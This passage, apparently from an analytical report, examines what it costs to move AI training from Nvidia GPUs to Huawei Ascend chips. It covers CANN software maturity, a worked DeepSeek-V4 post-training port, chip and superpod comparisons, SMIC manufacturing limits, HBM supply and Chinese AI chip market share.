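Public knowledge about CANN is also scarce. AI models almost always fail to write correct Ascend C on the first attempt, which *Don't Regenerate, Debug* attributes partly to a lack of training examples. *LiveCANNBench* (2026) calls the testing of AI coding on CANN "largely underexplored". Papers that present a new tool have a reason to stress the problem it solves, but *SLAI T-Rex* makes the same point by comparison with the amount of public CUDA code.

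Developers also need to match software versions. One installation guide for Triton-Ascend, the Ascend version of Triton, lists five CANN releases and recommends 8.5.0, with separate builds for the 910B and 910C. The project's quick-start guide recommends 9.0.0. CUDA has similar requirements. FlashKDA, for example, needs version 12.9. But CANN is younger, so a lab is more likely to need the newest release to get a missing operation, then find that another tool doesn't support that release yet.

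### Huawei opens the source code

Huawei announced on 5 August 2025 that it would open CANN. Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, set out the terms that September in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). He said Huawei intended to make its money from AI hardware and would publish the source code of most of CANN, along with its Mind series of tools, by the end of the year. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set, Huawei promised only open interfaces, which let other programs use these parts without revealing how they work.

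Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) listed the operators as due in September and Ascend C, the graph engine and other libraries as due in December. Huawei also promised developers 1,500 petaflops of computing power a year, which by its own ratings equals about 1,900 of its 910C chips.

CATLASS, the library of templates for matrix kernels, became open source in September 2025 and began to add support for the new Ascend 950 in March 2026. By May, CANN had more than 50 public code repositories and 800 operators, according to *鲲鹏昇腾开发者大会2026在京举办 共筑Agentic AI时代算力底座* (张, 2026). Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* reports that Huawei later released the intermediate language on which the BiSheng compiler is built. This went further than Huawei had promised for the compiler.

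CANN's open code is an advantage over CUDA for a lab with good engineers. Nvidia keeps the source of cuBLAS closed, so DeepSeek had to replace the library when it wanted sums computed in a fixed order. With CANN, a lab can edit the existing operator. Public code also gives AI models examples to learn from, and *LiveCANNBench* takes its 400 or so tasks from CANN repositories. The CANN project now publishes CANNBot, a set of instructions for AI agents that write Ascend kernels.

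The size of CANN's developer community is harder to judge. In September 2026 Huawei said that more than 5,200 developers were active in the community each month and that 61% of CANN's developers came from outside the company, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). If that share applies to the monthly figure, about 3,200 of the active developers are outsiders. Developers add more than 30,000 lines of code a day, including Huawei's own, according to 财联社's *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态* (2026). GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) mentions four million developers, but that probably refers to Kunpeng, Huawei's general-purpose processors, for which 张 gives 4.15 million. Nvidia's figure of 5.9 million isn't comparable with the 5,200 because it includes everyone who uses Nvidia's software.

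### Triton, TileLang and vLLM on Ascend

Huawei is also trying to make Ascend work with tools that developers already use. 张 reports that Huawei has matched more than 2,300 PyTorch functions to the standard versions. Developers can install Ascend support from PyTorch's website, and Huawei says Ascend is the first Chinese platform available there. These steps make it much easier to get a program running but do less for speed. The graph engine can speed up a model by optimising it as a whole, but in May Huawei listed this acceleration for only about 40 models.

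Triton and TileLang can make combined kernels quicker to write. TileLang-Ascend released kernels for DeepSeek-V4 on 24 April 2026, the same month DeepSeek released the model. But programmers using these languages still have to account for some details of the chip. Triton-Ascend's *Triton Operator Development Guide* explains how to choose the number of cores and the size of each block of data, and what to do when a block overflows the Unified Buffer. The *SLAI T-Rex* engineers rewrote Triton kernels that had made poor use of that buffer.

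Huawei has changed the hardware too. The Ascend 950 can run code written for individual threads, as Nvidia's chips do, alongside the older vector instructions. It also reads memory in pieces of 128 bytes, compared with 512 on earlier chips, so kernels fetch less unneeded data when they read small amounts from scattered locations. This should help with sparse attention. The new design makes the chip easier to program, but engineers will have to retune kernels they wrote for the 910C.

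Software support for Ascend has progressed furthest in inference. At a MiniMax event in December 2026, Huawei's Hu Ting said that the company had contributed a plug-in mechanism to the inference program vLLM (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*). Each chip maker can use it to connect its own kernels and memory management without changing the main program, and a new model that vLLM supports needs less work to run on Ascend. On 1 December, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models on Ascend chips. Chi and Xu report that it began answering after a median of 277 milliseconds, with inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens.

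The vLLM plug-in can also speed up the trial answers in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't help with pre-training.

### Huawei's aims and the work left for training

In September 2026 Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the company's goal in computing was "to become Nvidia". According to a translation in Zhou (2026), *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*, he wanted every large model in the world to run efficiently on Huawei's hardware, and thought fast progress in AI might weaken the protection CUDA gives Nvidia. That month Huawei also said developers had trained more than 40 language and multimodal models on Ascend from the start. Without the models' sizes, this total is little evidence of frontier training.

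CANN now covers the common operations, and outsiders can inspect and change most of its code. For training, it mainly lacks fast backward kernels for new model designs. Labs usually develop these designs on Nvidia chips, so the Ascend versions come later. More open code and better AI programmers should shorten the delay.

A lab can avoid part of the problem by designing its model for Ascend from the start. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei did this for a model they trained on 8,192 910Cs with MindSpore. They tuned the training system and adjusted the model's architecture to suit the chips, which are strong overall but relatively weak at vector work. Chi and Xu report that training became 15% to 30% faster.

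## What it costs to move a training run to Huawei chips

A lab that moves a training run from Nvidia to Ascend chips has to pay engineers to rewrite and test its code. The new code usually runs slowly at first, and a run may fail outright. During the delay, rivals keep releasing models. Most public estimates combine these costs, although wages are probably the smallest.

*Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* summarizes three estimates from an August 2026 SCMP article. One researcher thought that moving an established operation to Ascend could add at least 50% to a project's time and expense. For a widely used open model such as DeepSeek's, a few developers might need several extra weeks, because they can edit the code and build on other people's work. A difficult case could occupy about ten engineers for more than half a year. Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary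 puts the easy case at about a month and gives Kimi K3 as an example of a hard one. Neither summary names the people who gave the estimates, so it is hard to judge their experience with such moves.

In mid-2025, an executive at a leading Chinese technology company expected a switch to Huawei chips to disrupt AI development for about three months, according to *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia*.

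Both summaries describe the hard cases as closed models, which is odd for K3, since its weights are public. But weights are only enough to run a model. Training it also requires the training code, and Moonshot kept some of that private, including the backward kernel for K3's attention. The estimate of more than six months therefore makes most sense for outsiders. Moonshot's engineers have the code, but they would still have to port the unreleased parts themselves.

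Huawei announced support for training K3 on Ascend as soon as Moonshot released the weights, according to *Huawei Announces Day-Zero Ascend Support for Moonshot AI's 2.8T Kimi K3 Model*. This is consistent with the six-month estimate, because "support" can mean only that a training program runs, and it may still be several times too slow.

### A worked case: DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend

*SLAI T-Rex* describes how a team post-trained DeepSeek-V4 on Huawei chips, and shows what the work involves. Feng reports that Huawei worked with the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other Shenzhen research organisations, and that the team used at least 1,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. The Shenzhen government announced the result on 5 June 2026, within ten weeks of V4's release. That roughly fits SCMP's estimate of several weeks for an open model, but this team had Huawei's help and started from an open-source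 recipe for training V4 on Ascend. The paper, which describes the team's optimisations, followed in July.

A port has five main steps. Engineers replace the kernels, check that the numbers still match, redivide the work among the chips, tune the communication between them, and show that a long run is stable. In practice they go back and forth between these steps, because dividing the work differently changes the size of the matrices and therefore which kernel is best.

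### Replacing the kernels

Every operation in the model needs an Ascend kernel for the forward pass and another for the backward pass. Where a combined kernel is missing, PyTorch runs a chain of small kernels instead. The SLAI engineers replaced several of these chains.

V4's experts use an activation function that limits very large values before multiplying two halves of the data together. PyTorch ran this function's forward pass as six small operations. The engineers replaced them with one kernel that keeps the intermediate values on the chip, and the time per training step fell from 1.48 seconds to 0.17. They also derived the gradient formula by hand and wrote it as a single kernel, which made the backward pass 3.3 times as fast.

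Another problem was V4's method for encoding each token's position. It rotates pairs of numbers, which the original code did with complex numbers, but Ascend hardware has no complex number type. The engineers wrote out the same rotation in ordinary arithmetic:

**(a, b) → (a cos θ − b sin θ, a sin θ + b cos θ)**

The kernel multiplies each pair of numbers by the cosine, multiplies a swapped copy of the pair by the sine with one sign reversed, and adds the results. The forward pass became 2.3 times as fast and the backward pass 3.5 times as fast.

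The most time-consuming kernel, the backward pass of sparse attention, improved much less. Neighbouring tokens use almost exactly the same earlier tokens, but the original kernel fetched that data separately for each token. An AI agent rewrote the kernel to handle several tokens together. The new version was only 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast as the original, even though the agent could test each attempt on real chips.

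This work requires people who know the chip well. *AscendCraft* (2026) describes writing fast kernels as time-consuming work for experts. In 2025, companies that ported training code often needed Huawei's engineers to debug and tune it.

### Matching the numbers

A fast kernel is useless for training if it gives the wrong gradients. The engineers checked their formula for the activation function symbolically, then compared the kernel's output with the gradients PyTorch calculated automatically. Their tests included values right at the limit, where a mistake is easy to make.

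For long sums, where a different order of addition changes the last digits, they measured the relative error:

**relative error = ‖new result − reference‖ ÷ ‖reference‖**

The double bars mean the size of a list of numbers, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. A strict limit on this error rejects good kernels, but a loose one can miss a small bias that pushes the weights in the same direction at every step.

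Number formats cause similar trouble. In one part of the model, the original code converted 16-bit numbers to 32-bit ones early on, so every later kernel in that part had to move twice as much data. The engineers changed the code to move 16-bit numbers and convert them to 32 bits only inside the cores, for the sums that needed the precision. Conversion time per step fell from 241 to 8 milliseconds in the forward pass and from 172 to 6 milliseconds in the backward pass. Such a change also alters where rounding happens, so it needs its own check.

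A lab that has both Nvidia and Huawei chips can also train the same small model on each, from the same starting weights and text, and see whether the two error curves stay close. This uses a lot of chip time but can catch mistakes that tests of single kernels miss.

### Dividing the work again

V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters don't fit on one chip, so a training system has to split the model across many chips. The best split depends on the chip's memory and its connections to other chips, so a lab's settings for Nvidia chips may be wrong for Ascend.

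Each of the SLAI team's NPUs had 64 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H800. The engineers divided the attention matrices between only two NPUs and left the experts' matrices whole. Dividing every large matrix among four NPUs was a simple way to fit the model, but it required the NPUs to combine their partial results in layer after layer. To save NPU memory, the engineers moved the optimiser's data to the server's ordinary memory. The NPU updates one portion of the weights while the system fetches the data for the next.

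The engineers also rejected a variant of DeepSeek's schedule, which runs computation while data moves between experts. On Huawei's superpod, this traffic made up only 14.5% of communication time. The schedule would also have needed roughly twice as much memory for weights and gradients, and memory use already peaked at 52 to 55 of each NPU's 64 gigabytes. The engineers instead gave each NPU several smaller blocks of layers, which reduced the time it spent waiting for data from other blocks.

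DeepSeek's schedule was one of the main engineering achievements of V3, but it was of little use on Huawei's Ascend chips. A lab that copies its Nvidia setup to Ascend may keep fixes it no longer needs and overlook new problems.

### Tuning communication

Communication took 52% of the total kernel time in the training step the team profiled, and most of that communication was unrelated to the experts.

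| Traffic | Share of communication time | Share of all kernel time |
|---|---|---|
| Combining partial results and gradients | 48.4% | 25.2% |
| Passing data between blocks of layers | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 14.5% | 7.6% |

Much of the time counted as passing data between blocks was spent waiting for NPUs that had more work than others, so faster links would not have fixed the delay.

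The engineers removed another delay by changing the order of operations. The NPUs can't exchange tokens until they have a count of how many each expert will receive. V4 also has a shared expert that processes every token and doesn't depend on those counts, so the team ran it during the wait.

### What the tuning achieved

Together, these changes raised utilisation from 11.67% to 34.22%. The baseline was the open-source Ascend recipe, not a run on Nvidia chips.

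The table shows how this difference would affect a full pre-training run of V4-Pro on 2,048 chips. It uses the formula from the first section and a theoretical speed of 707 trillion operations per second for the 910C.

| Chip | Utilisation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 35% | 158 days |
| 910C, after tuning | 34.22% | 227 days |
| 910C, before tuning | 11.67% | 664 days |

The gap between the first two rows is almost entirely due to the slower chip, and the gap between the last two is due to software. Even the tuned run takes 44% longer than the one on H800s. That is close to the 50% in SCMP's article, although it isn't known how the researcher arrived at that figure. A lab can make up for slower chips by using more of them, but at 11.67% utilisation it would need more than four times as many 910Cs as H800s.

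These times are only a rough guide. The team measured utilisation in post-training, and it could well be lower on a larger cluster. The percentages for the two chips also come from different models and may reflect different ways of counting operations.

### Showing that a long run is stable

The team tested stability on V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. It trained on 128 NPUs in eight servers for 800 steps, each with 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The log showed no skipped steps and no invalid numbers, and the error fell steadily before levelling off. At most, the run covered:

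**800 × 128 × 8,192 ≈ 0.84 billion tokens**

DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 39,000 times as many as the Ascend test used. A fault that appears once in every 100 billion tokens would probably not show up in that test, but it would occur about 330 times during pre-training.

The test was also easier because the model had already finished pre-training and was learning from examples that V4-Flash itself had helped write, so by the end it could predict them very well. Post-training also usually changes the weights in much smaller steps than pre-training, which gives numerical errors less chance to grow.

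The number of hardware faults in a training run depends on how many chips it uses as well as how long it lasts. If each chip had a fault that stopped the run once every five years on average, a cluster of 128 chips would stop about every two weeks, and one of 2,048 chips about every 21 hours. A lab using the larger cluster needs to save its work often and restart quickly, neither of which matters much in a short test.

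A Huawei-led team showed that Ascend chips can handle full post-training of a very large model, including the backward pass. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameter models* points out that this doesn't demonstrate that the chips can pre-train one from scratch. That uncertainty is a costly risk for a lab about to commit thousands of chips for several months.

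### DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025

DeepSeek reportedly ran into this problem a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model* says that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips. Training suffered from unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limits of CANN. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run, according to two people cited in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training but kept working with Huawei on inference.

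The account comes from unnamed sources and omits technical details such as how many chips DeepSeek used and how far the runs got. It isn't clear whether the failure was in pre-training or post-training. DeepSeek had made its previous reasoning model, R1, by post-training V3, and may have planned to make R2 the same way. Ascend also wasn't the only reported cause of R2's delay, since another person said that labelling the training data had taken longer than expected.

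DeepSeek has some of the best engineers in the field for this kind of work, and it had Huawei staff on site. If they failed to get a training run working on Huawei chips, money and skill could not guarantee a successful move in 2025.

The success with V4 in 2026 suggests that conditions have improved, perhaps partly because of better hardware. The SLAI team used Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a superpod of 384 chips whose fast links sped up the traffic between experts. The system debuted in July 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), a month before news of DeepSeek's failure, so DeepSeek may have made its attempts on machines with slower connections. CANN also gained many kernels and tools in the following year. No one has published results from the same training run on both the old and new systems, so it is impossible to say how much each change helped.

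### Wages, chip time and delay

Suppose an engineer costs a lab $300,000 a year, including benefits and equipment. In SCMP's hard case, ten engineers work for half a year, which would cost $1.5 million. That is 1% of $150 million, DePue's lower estimate for the price of the largest Blackwell cluster in his study.

That percentage makes porting look a little too cheap, because a cluster lasts for many training runs. If the lab spreads the $150 million over four years, the chips cost about $3.1 million a month. A 2.5-month run then uses $7.8 million of chip time, and the wages equal about a fifth of that. The next table compares the wages with other possible costs, assuming an Ascend cluster costs the same and ignoring electricity.

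| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Ten engineers for half a year | $1.5 million |
| Failed run | The lab throws away one month of training | $3.1 million |
| Slower run | The run takes 50% longer | $3.9 million |
| Untuned software | Utilisation is about a third of what it should be | $15 million |

The last row shows why a lab should not save money on engineers. In a single run of this size, the SLAI team's tuning would save about ten times the wages for five engineer-years. For a small developer with a $10 million cluster, those wages would be 15% of the hardware's price, but such a developer is more likely to adapt an open model that others have already ported.

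Delay is harder to estimate and could do the most damage. Moonshot released Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 about six months apart, so a six-month delay would put it a whole generation behind. MiniMax released M2.7 and M3 only two months apart. Users of open-weight models can switch quickly to a better one, and a model that would have led in January may attract little attention in July. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors. That estimate covers the effects of export controls, a crackdown on training models on rivals' outputs, and immature Chinese chips and software, so porting accounts for only part of it.

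A lab can avoid some of the delay by continuing to train on Nvidia chips while a separate team prepares the Ascend version. This requires a second set of chips for testing and takes kernel engineers away from the lab's next model. These engineers are scarce, so their time is probably worth much more to the lab than their salaries. In mid-2025, most Chinese technology companies were considering the more cautious option of training on their existing Nvidia chips and running inference on Chinese ones.

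### What the next port can reuse

The main objection to these figures is that a lab ports its software once and benefits for years, which is partly right. Huawei had tuned ordinary matrix multiplication to run well on Ascend long before the SLAI team began. The team could also start from other people's training software and recipe.

More of this shared work is becoming available. *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two companies published libraries for computation and communication, along with support for writing Ascend kernels in TileLang. A lab that ports its code now can use tools that DeepSeek did not have in 2025. Labs can also reuse their experience with domestic chips, and Shen reports that a growing number of Chinese labs are trying these chips for earlier stages of training.

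But much of the work has to be redone for each new model. In the SLAI team's profile, matrix multiplication and similar operations took only a third of the computing time, and many of the remaining operations were specific to V4's design. A model with Kimi K3's attention would need different kernels. Labs on Nvidia chips also rewrite kernels, so only the additional work on Ascend is due to switching. A lab that trains on both platforms has to write and test every new kernel for both.

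If the first port takes five engineer-years and each of the next three models takes one, the total at the same salary is $2.4 million. That averages $600,000 per model, compared with $1.5 million for the first port alone. The risk of a failed run should also fall once the lab has completed a long one. But slower chips would still delay every run. In the V4-Pro example, a lab with 2,048 tuned 910Cs needs 69 more days than it would with H800s, and each later run of the same size would take that much longer too unless the lab bought more chips.

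## How Chinese chips compare and how many can be made

Huawei's chips do arithmetic much more slowly than Nvidia's newest ones, and Huawei can't make enough of them. Both problems help keep Chinese labs on Nvidia chips, along with the software problems that SCMP's insiders mostly blamed.

### Chip against chip

The table gives arithmetic speeds in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of operations per second. Link speeds count both directions. A dash means that the chip lacks the format or that no firm figure is available.

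| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Links (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 0.4 |
| H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.5 (integers only) | – | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Ascend 950PR | – | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Ascend 950DT | – | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 | 2 |
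| Ascend 960DT (planned) | – | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | 2.2 |

Most of the Ascend figures come from Xu's 2025 speech and Epoch AI. The 960DT's arithmetic speeds are from 李's *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (2026), and its memory figures are from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Its link speed follows from Huawei's 2025 plan.

The gap depends on the number format. A B300 is nearly seven times as fast as a 950DT with 4-bit numbers but 4.5 times as fast with 8-bit ones. Labs such as DeepSeek do most of their pre-training arithmetic in 8 or 16 bits, so the 4-bit comparison overstates the gap for training. Compared with the H800, the 950DT has half the 8-bit speed, faster memory and five times the link speed.

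The 910C has a different weakness. It handles 8-bit integers but not the 8-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek trained with. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, 8-bit integers are about as efficient as 8-bit floating-point numbers for running a finished model. Training with integers is harder because gradients range from very large to very small, and evenly spaced integers represent that range poorly. A lab using 910Cs would probably do most of its training in 16 bits, at less than half the speed an H800 reaches in 8 bits.

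The 950 series added the missing format, but it isn't clearly a faster chip. Both the 910C and the 950 contain two pieces of silicon, called dies. Each die is about 665 square millimetres in the 910C, but Epoch AI estimates only about 400 in the 950. Xu said that Huawei's superpod of 8,192 950DTs would train models 17 times as fast as one of 384 910Cs, but it has 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would contribute only about 80% as much as a 910C. Some of that shortfall could come from the difficulty of coordinating so many chips.

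Less information is public about the other Chinese designers' chips. Alibaba launched the Zhenwu V900 in 2026 as China's most advanced domestic AI chip, according to China Money Network, which gives no speed or memory figures. Analysts have usually compared Cambricon's main 2025 product, the Siyuan 590, with Nvidia's A100. If it matches the A100, it would have about a third of an H800's 16-bit speed.

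*Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Huawei expects to have the 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of its earlier schedule. The chip should roughly match Nvidia's H200 in 8-bit arithmetic and have twice as much memory. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to be the first Huawei chip to come close to the B200, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia introduced in late 2024. Nvidia's Rubin chips succeed the Blackwell generation.

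### How superpods make up for weaker chips

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by linking more of them. In an ordinary Nvidia cluster of the H800 generation, the eight chips in a server share fast links, but data going to other servers travels over a slower network. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 superpod extends the fast links to all 384 of its 910C chips. Data moves less than 3% more slowly between servers than within a server, and takes less than a microsecond longer to arrive.

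This suits mixture-of-experts models. A lab using a superpod could drop DeepSeek's limit of four servers per token. The superpod also has about 49 terabytes of memory. Counted the same way as for DeepSeek-V3, the weights, gradients and optimiser data of the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up about 19 terabytes, so they would fit in one superpod.

The next table compares the CloudMatrix384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. The power figures are SemiAnalysis estimates from April 2025.

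| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
| Links between chips | Copper and optical | Copper |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per petaflop | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW |

Huawei's system is faster, but for the same amount of arithmetic it needs 3.2 times as many chips and 2.3 times as much power.

Electricity is a fairly small part of training costs. At 1.46 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the system's power use, 2,048 tuned 910Cs would use about 16 gigawatt-hours to train V4-Pro in 227 days. That electricity would cost $1.3 million at eight US cents per kilowatt-hour. The same number of Blackwell chips would finish in about 70 days and use around $550,000 of electricity. The $750,000 difference is unlikely to decide which chips a lab buys, though finding a site with enough power could be difficult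 for much larger clusters.

Cabling and failures are more serious. Each of the CloudMatrix384's 48 servers contains seven switch chips, and each of those connects to 16 switches in separate racks:

**48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links**

These links are optical because copper cables can connect at most two cabinets. Xu said in 2025 that existing optical cables had the range but weren't reliable enough. If each link failed once in 50 years on average, one superpod would lose a link every three or four days, and a cluster of 2,048 chips would lose one about every 15 hours. The hardware has to route around the fault quickly, or the whole training run stops. Xu said Huawei's new design detects a fault and switches paths within about 100 nanoseconds, and makes optical connections 100 times more reliable. Huawei has not supported these claims with failure records from a long training run.

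Huawei has also delivered smaller superpods than it promised. In 2025 it planned a superpod of 8,192 950DT chips, in 160 cabinets occupying 1,000 square metres, followed by one of 15,488 960-series chips. The Atlas 950 superpod it showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips (Jin, 2026, *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*). The maximum for the 960 is now 4,096 chips, according to Xinhua. Huawei may still connect several of these systems into a larger one, since its original design combined eight groups of 1,024 chips. But the new limits suggest that linking 8,192 chips closely was harder, or less useful to customers, than the company expected.

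Larger superpods also lose one of the CloudMatrix384's main advantages, a network with enough capacity for every chip to send data at full speed at the same time. Epoch AI argues that Huawei can't build such a network for thousands of chips. In the 8,192-chip design, data for a distant chip passes through shared connections that can become congested. A 950 can exchange data with the network at the 2 terabytes per second shown in the table, but two distant chips may get much less. Programmers therefore have to keep most traffic between nearby chips, which makes porting harder. For the 960, Huawei is moving the conversion of electrical signals into light closer to the chip, to within a few centimetres. Xinhua reports that this should reduce power use, delay and cabling problems.

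李 reports that Huawei says the networking protocol behind its superpods raises utilisation in clusters of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%. At 20%, such a cluster does about as much work as 57,000 chips at 35%. If customers see the same improvement in their training runs, it will help more than many improvements to the chips themselves.

### Manufacturing and memory

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the dies for the 950. US export controls prevent it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print transistor patterns onto silicon, so it has to build up fine patterns in several passes with older machines. This is slower and allows more errors. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process the Taiwanese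 company TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin. Xu said that mainland China would lag behind in manufacturing technology for a relatively long time.

A larger die could make up for the lower density, but it is also more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, a simple formula gives the yield, or the share of dies that work:

**yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)**

SMIC and Huawei don't publish yields, the share of dies that work, for the Ascend. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect rate, about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 35% of 400-square-millimetre ones. A silicon wafer also has room for more of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get more than three times as many working dies from each wafer at the smaller size. This probably explains why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller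 even though that made the chip slower. Many of the 910C's larger dies came from TSMC, through a company that Huawei used to get around US controls.

The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks from foreign suppliers before US controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in volume.

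Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The mix depends on which memory Huawei can get.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, so the last row and part of the 910C total could be far from the true figures. The first row is more reliable because it matches a press report of Huawei's plans. Altogether, the 1.5 million chips have the arithmetic speed of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in the same year. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

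The shortage affects other Chinese designers as well. China Money Network puts the supply of Chinese AI chips in 2026 at 3.5 million, including about one million made abroad, and demand at more than five million. On those figures, at least 30% of demand would go unmet. The true shortfall could be smaller, because companies that expect a shortage often order more than they need.

Benjamin Ho, the Maybank strategist, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. The 98% probably covers all of SMIC's products, most of which need less advanced processes than an Ascend, so the waiting time is more direct evidence that AI chips are scarce. Huawei is also looking for customers abroad, including in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to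 Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Any exports would come out of the same limited supply.

### MiniMax and its M4 model

On 6 December 2026, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new leading model, M4, 50 points out of 100. Chi and Xu report that he called limited computing power the biggest constraint in building it. A founder might rather blame a shortage than his own team, but MiniMax's technical account of M4 shows how much of the design responded to a lack of chips and memory.

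M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. MiniMax calls HBM capacity a primary constraint on its research and development, partly because HBM is scarce in China. Its engineers designed a form of attention that needs a quarter as much KV cache per token as the previous version. While the model writes an answer, they keep most of that cache on solid-state drives, which are much slower than HBM but far cheaper. The system predicts which parts of the cache the next layer will need and fetches them while the current layer is calculating.

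MiniMax says that at 100 tokens per second, M4 on Huawei's 950DT achieves three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. The result shows that a lab can design a model around a Chinese chip's weaknesses well enough to serve it at competitive speed. It doesn't show that the 950DT is the better chip, because the comparison uses two different models, and M4 would presumably run faster than K3.1 on a GB300 too.

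MiniMax also designed M4 to run efficiently on several families of chips so that it could use whatever chips it could get. It had therefore already done much of the work of porting, but computing power was still the main limit. This is strong evidence that software is not the only serious obstacle.

### Market share and what the chips are for

Li reported that Chinese chips had passed half of China's market by July 2026 without displacing Nvidia in frontier training. Pre-training leading models takes very few of the chips that Chinese companies buy. DePue's best estimates for five training runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips add up to at most 9,250 chips. That is equivalent to less than 0.5% of the data-centre accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, which Chi and Xu put at about 2.008 million. Chinese suppliers could therefore win nearly the whole market even if all five runs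 stayed on Nvidia chips.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for the share of these chips that companies use for inference, but Huawei's production gives a rough lower bound. Half of the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are 950PRs, which Huawei built for recommendation systems and for the first stage of inference, when the model reads the user's text. The 910C and 950DT can handle both training and inference, and many of them run inference. More than half of Huawei's output therefore probably goes to inference and recommendations.

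Even a lab's research computing includes a lot of inference. At MiniMax, reinforcement learning and evaluation take 30% to 40% of the computing used for research and development, and a lab can move much of that work to Chinese chips.

Estimates of market share vary widely. Hutong Research estimates that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. The research firm TrendForce estimates that all foreign suppliers together had only 34% of China's AI server market that year and forecasts 21% for 2026, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers to have 56% in 2026, and chips that internet companies design for themselves to make up the other 23%.

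Nvidia can't have had 55% of a market in which foreign suppliers had 34%, so the two firms must be measuring different things or one of them is wrong. Analysts can measure market share by number of chips, money or computing power. Nvidia's chips tend to cost more and work faster, so its share is usually lower when analysts count chips. The figures also depend on how they count workstation cards and smuggled chips.

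By a rough calculation, Chinese chips can make up nearly four-fifths of domestic sales while supplying less than half of the computing power that Chinese companies use. If 79 of every 100 chips sold in China are Chinese, with the average speed of Huawei's 2026 output, and the other 21 are as fast as an H100, the Chinese chips supply about 69% of the computing power. But Chinese companies also get roughly 30% of their computing power from data centres abroad. If all of that runs on Nvidia chips, the Chinese share falls to about 48%. This is only an illustration, because it mixes one year's sales with capacity that companies already had.

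Chip counts can also hide large differences in speed among Chinese chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the country's AI computing production, yet Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips are only 43% of the 3.5 million chips in China Money Network's estimate. For both the 80% share and the 3.5 million total to be right, the other two million chips would have to average about a ninth of an H100's speed. Either the 3.5 million includes many small inference cards or one of the estimates is very wrong.

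### If CANN ran all CUDA code

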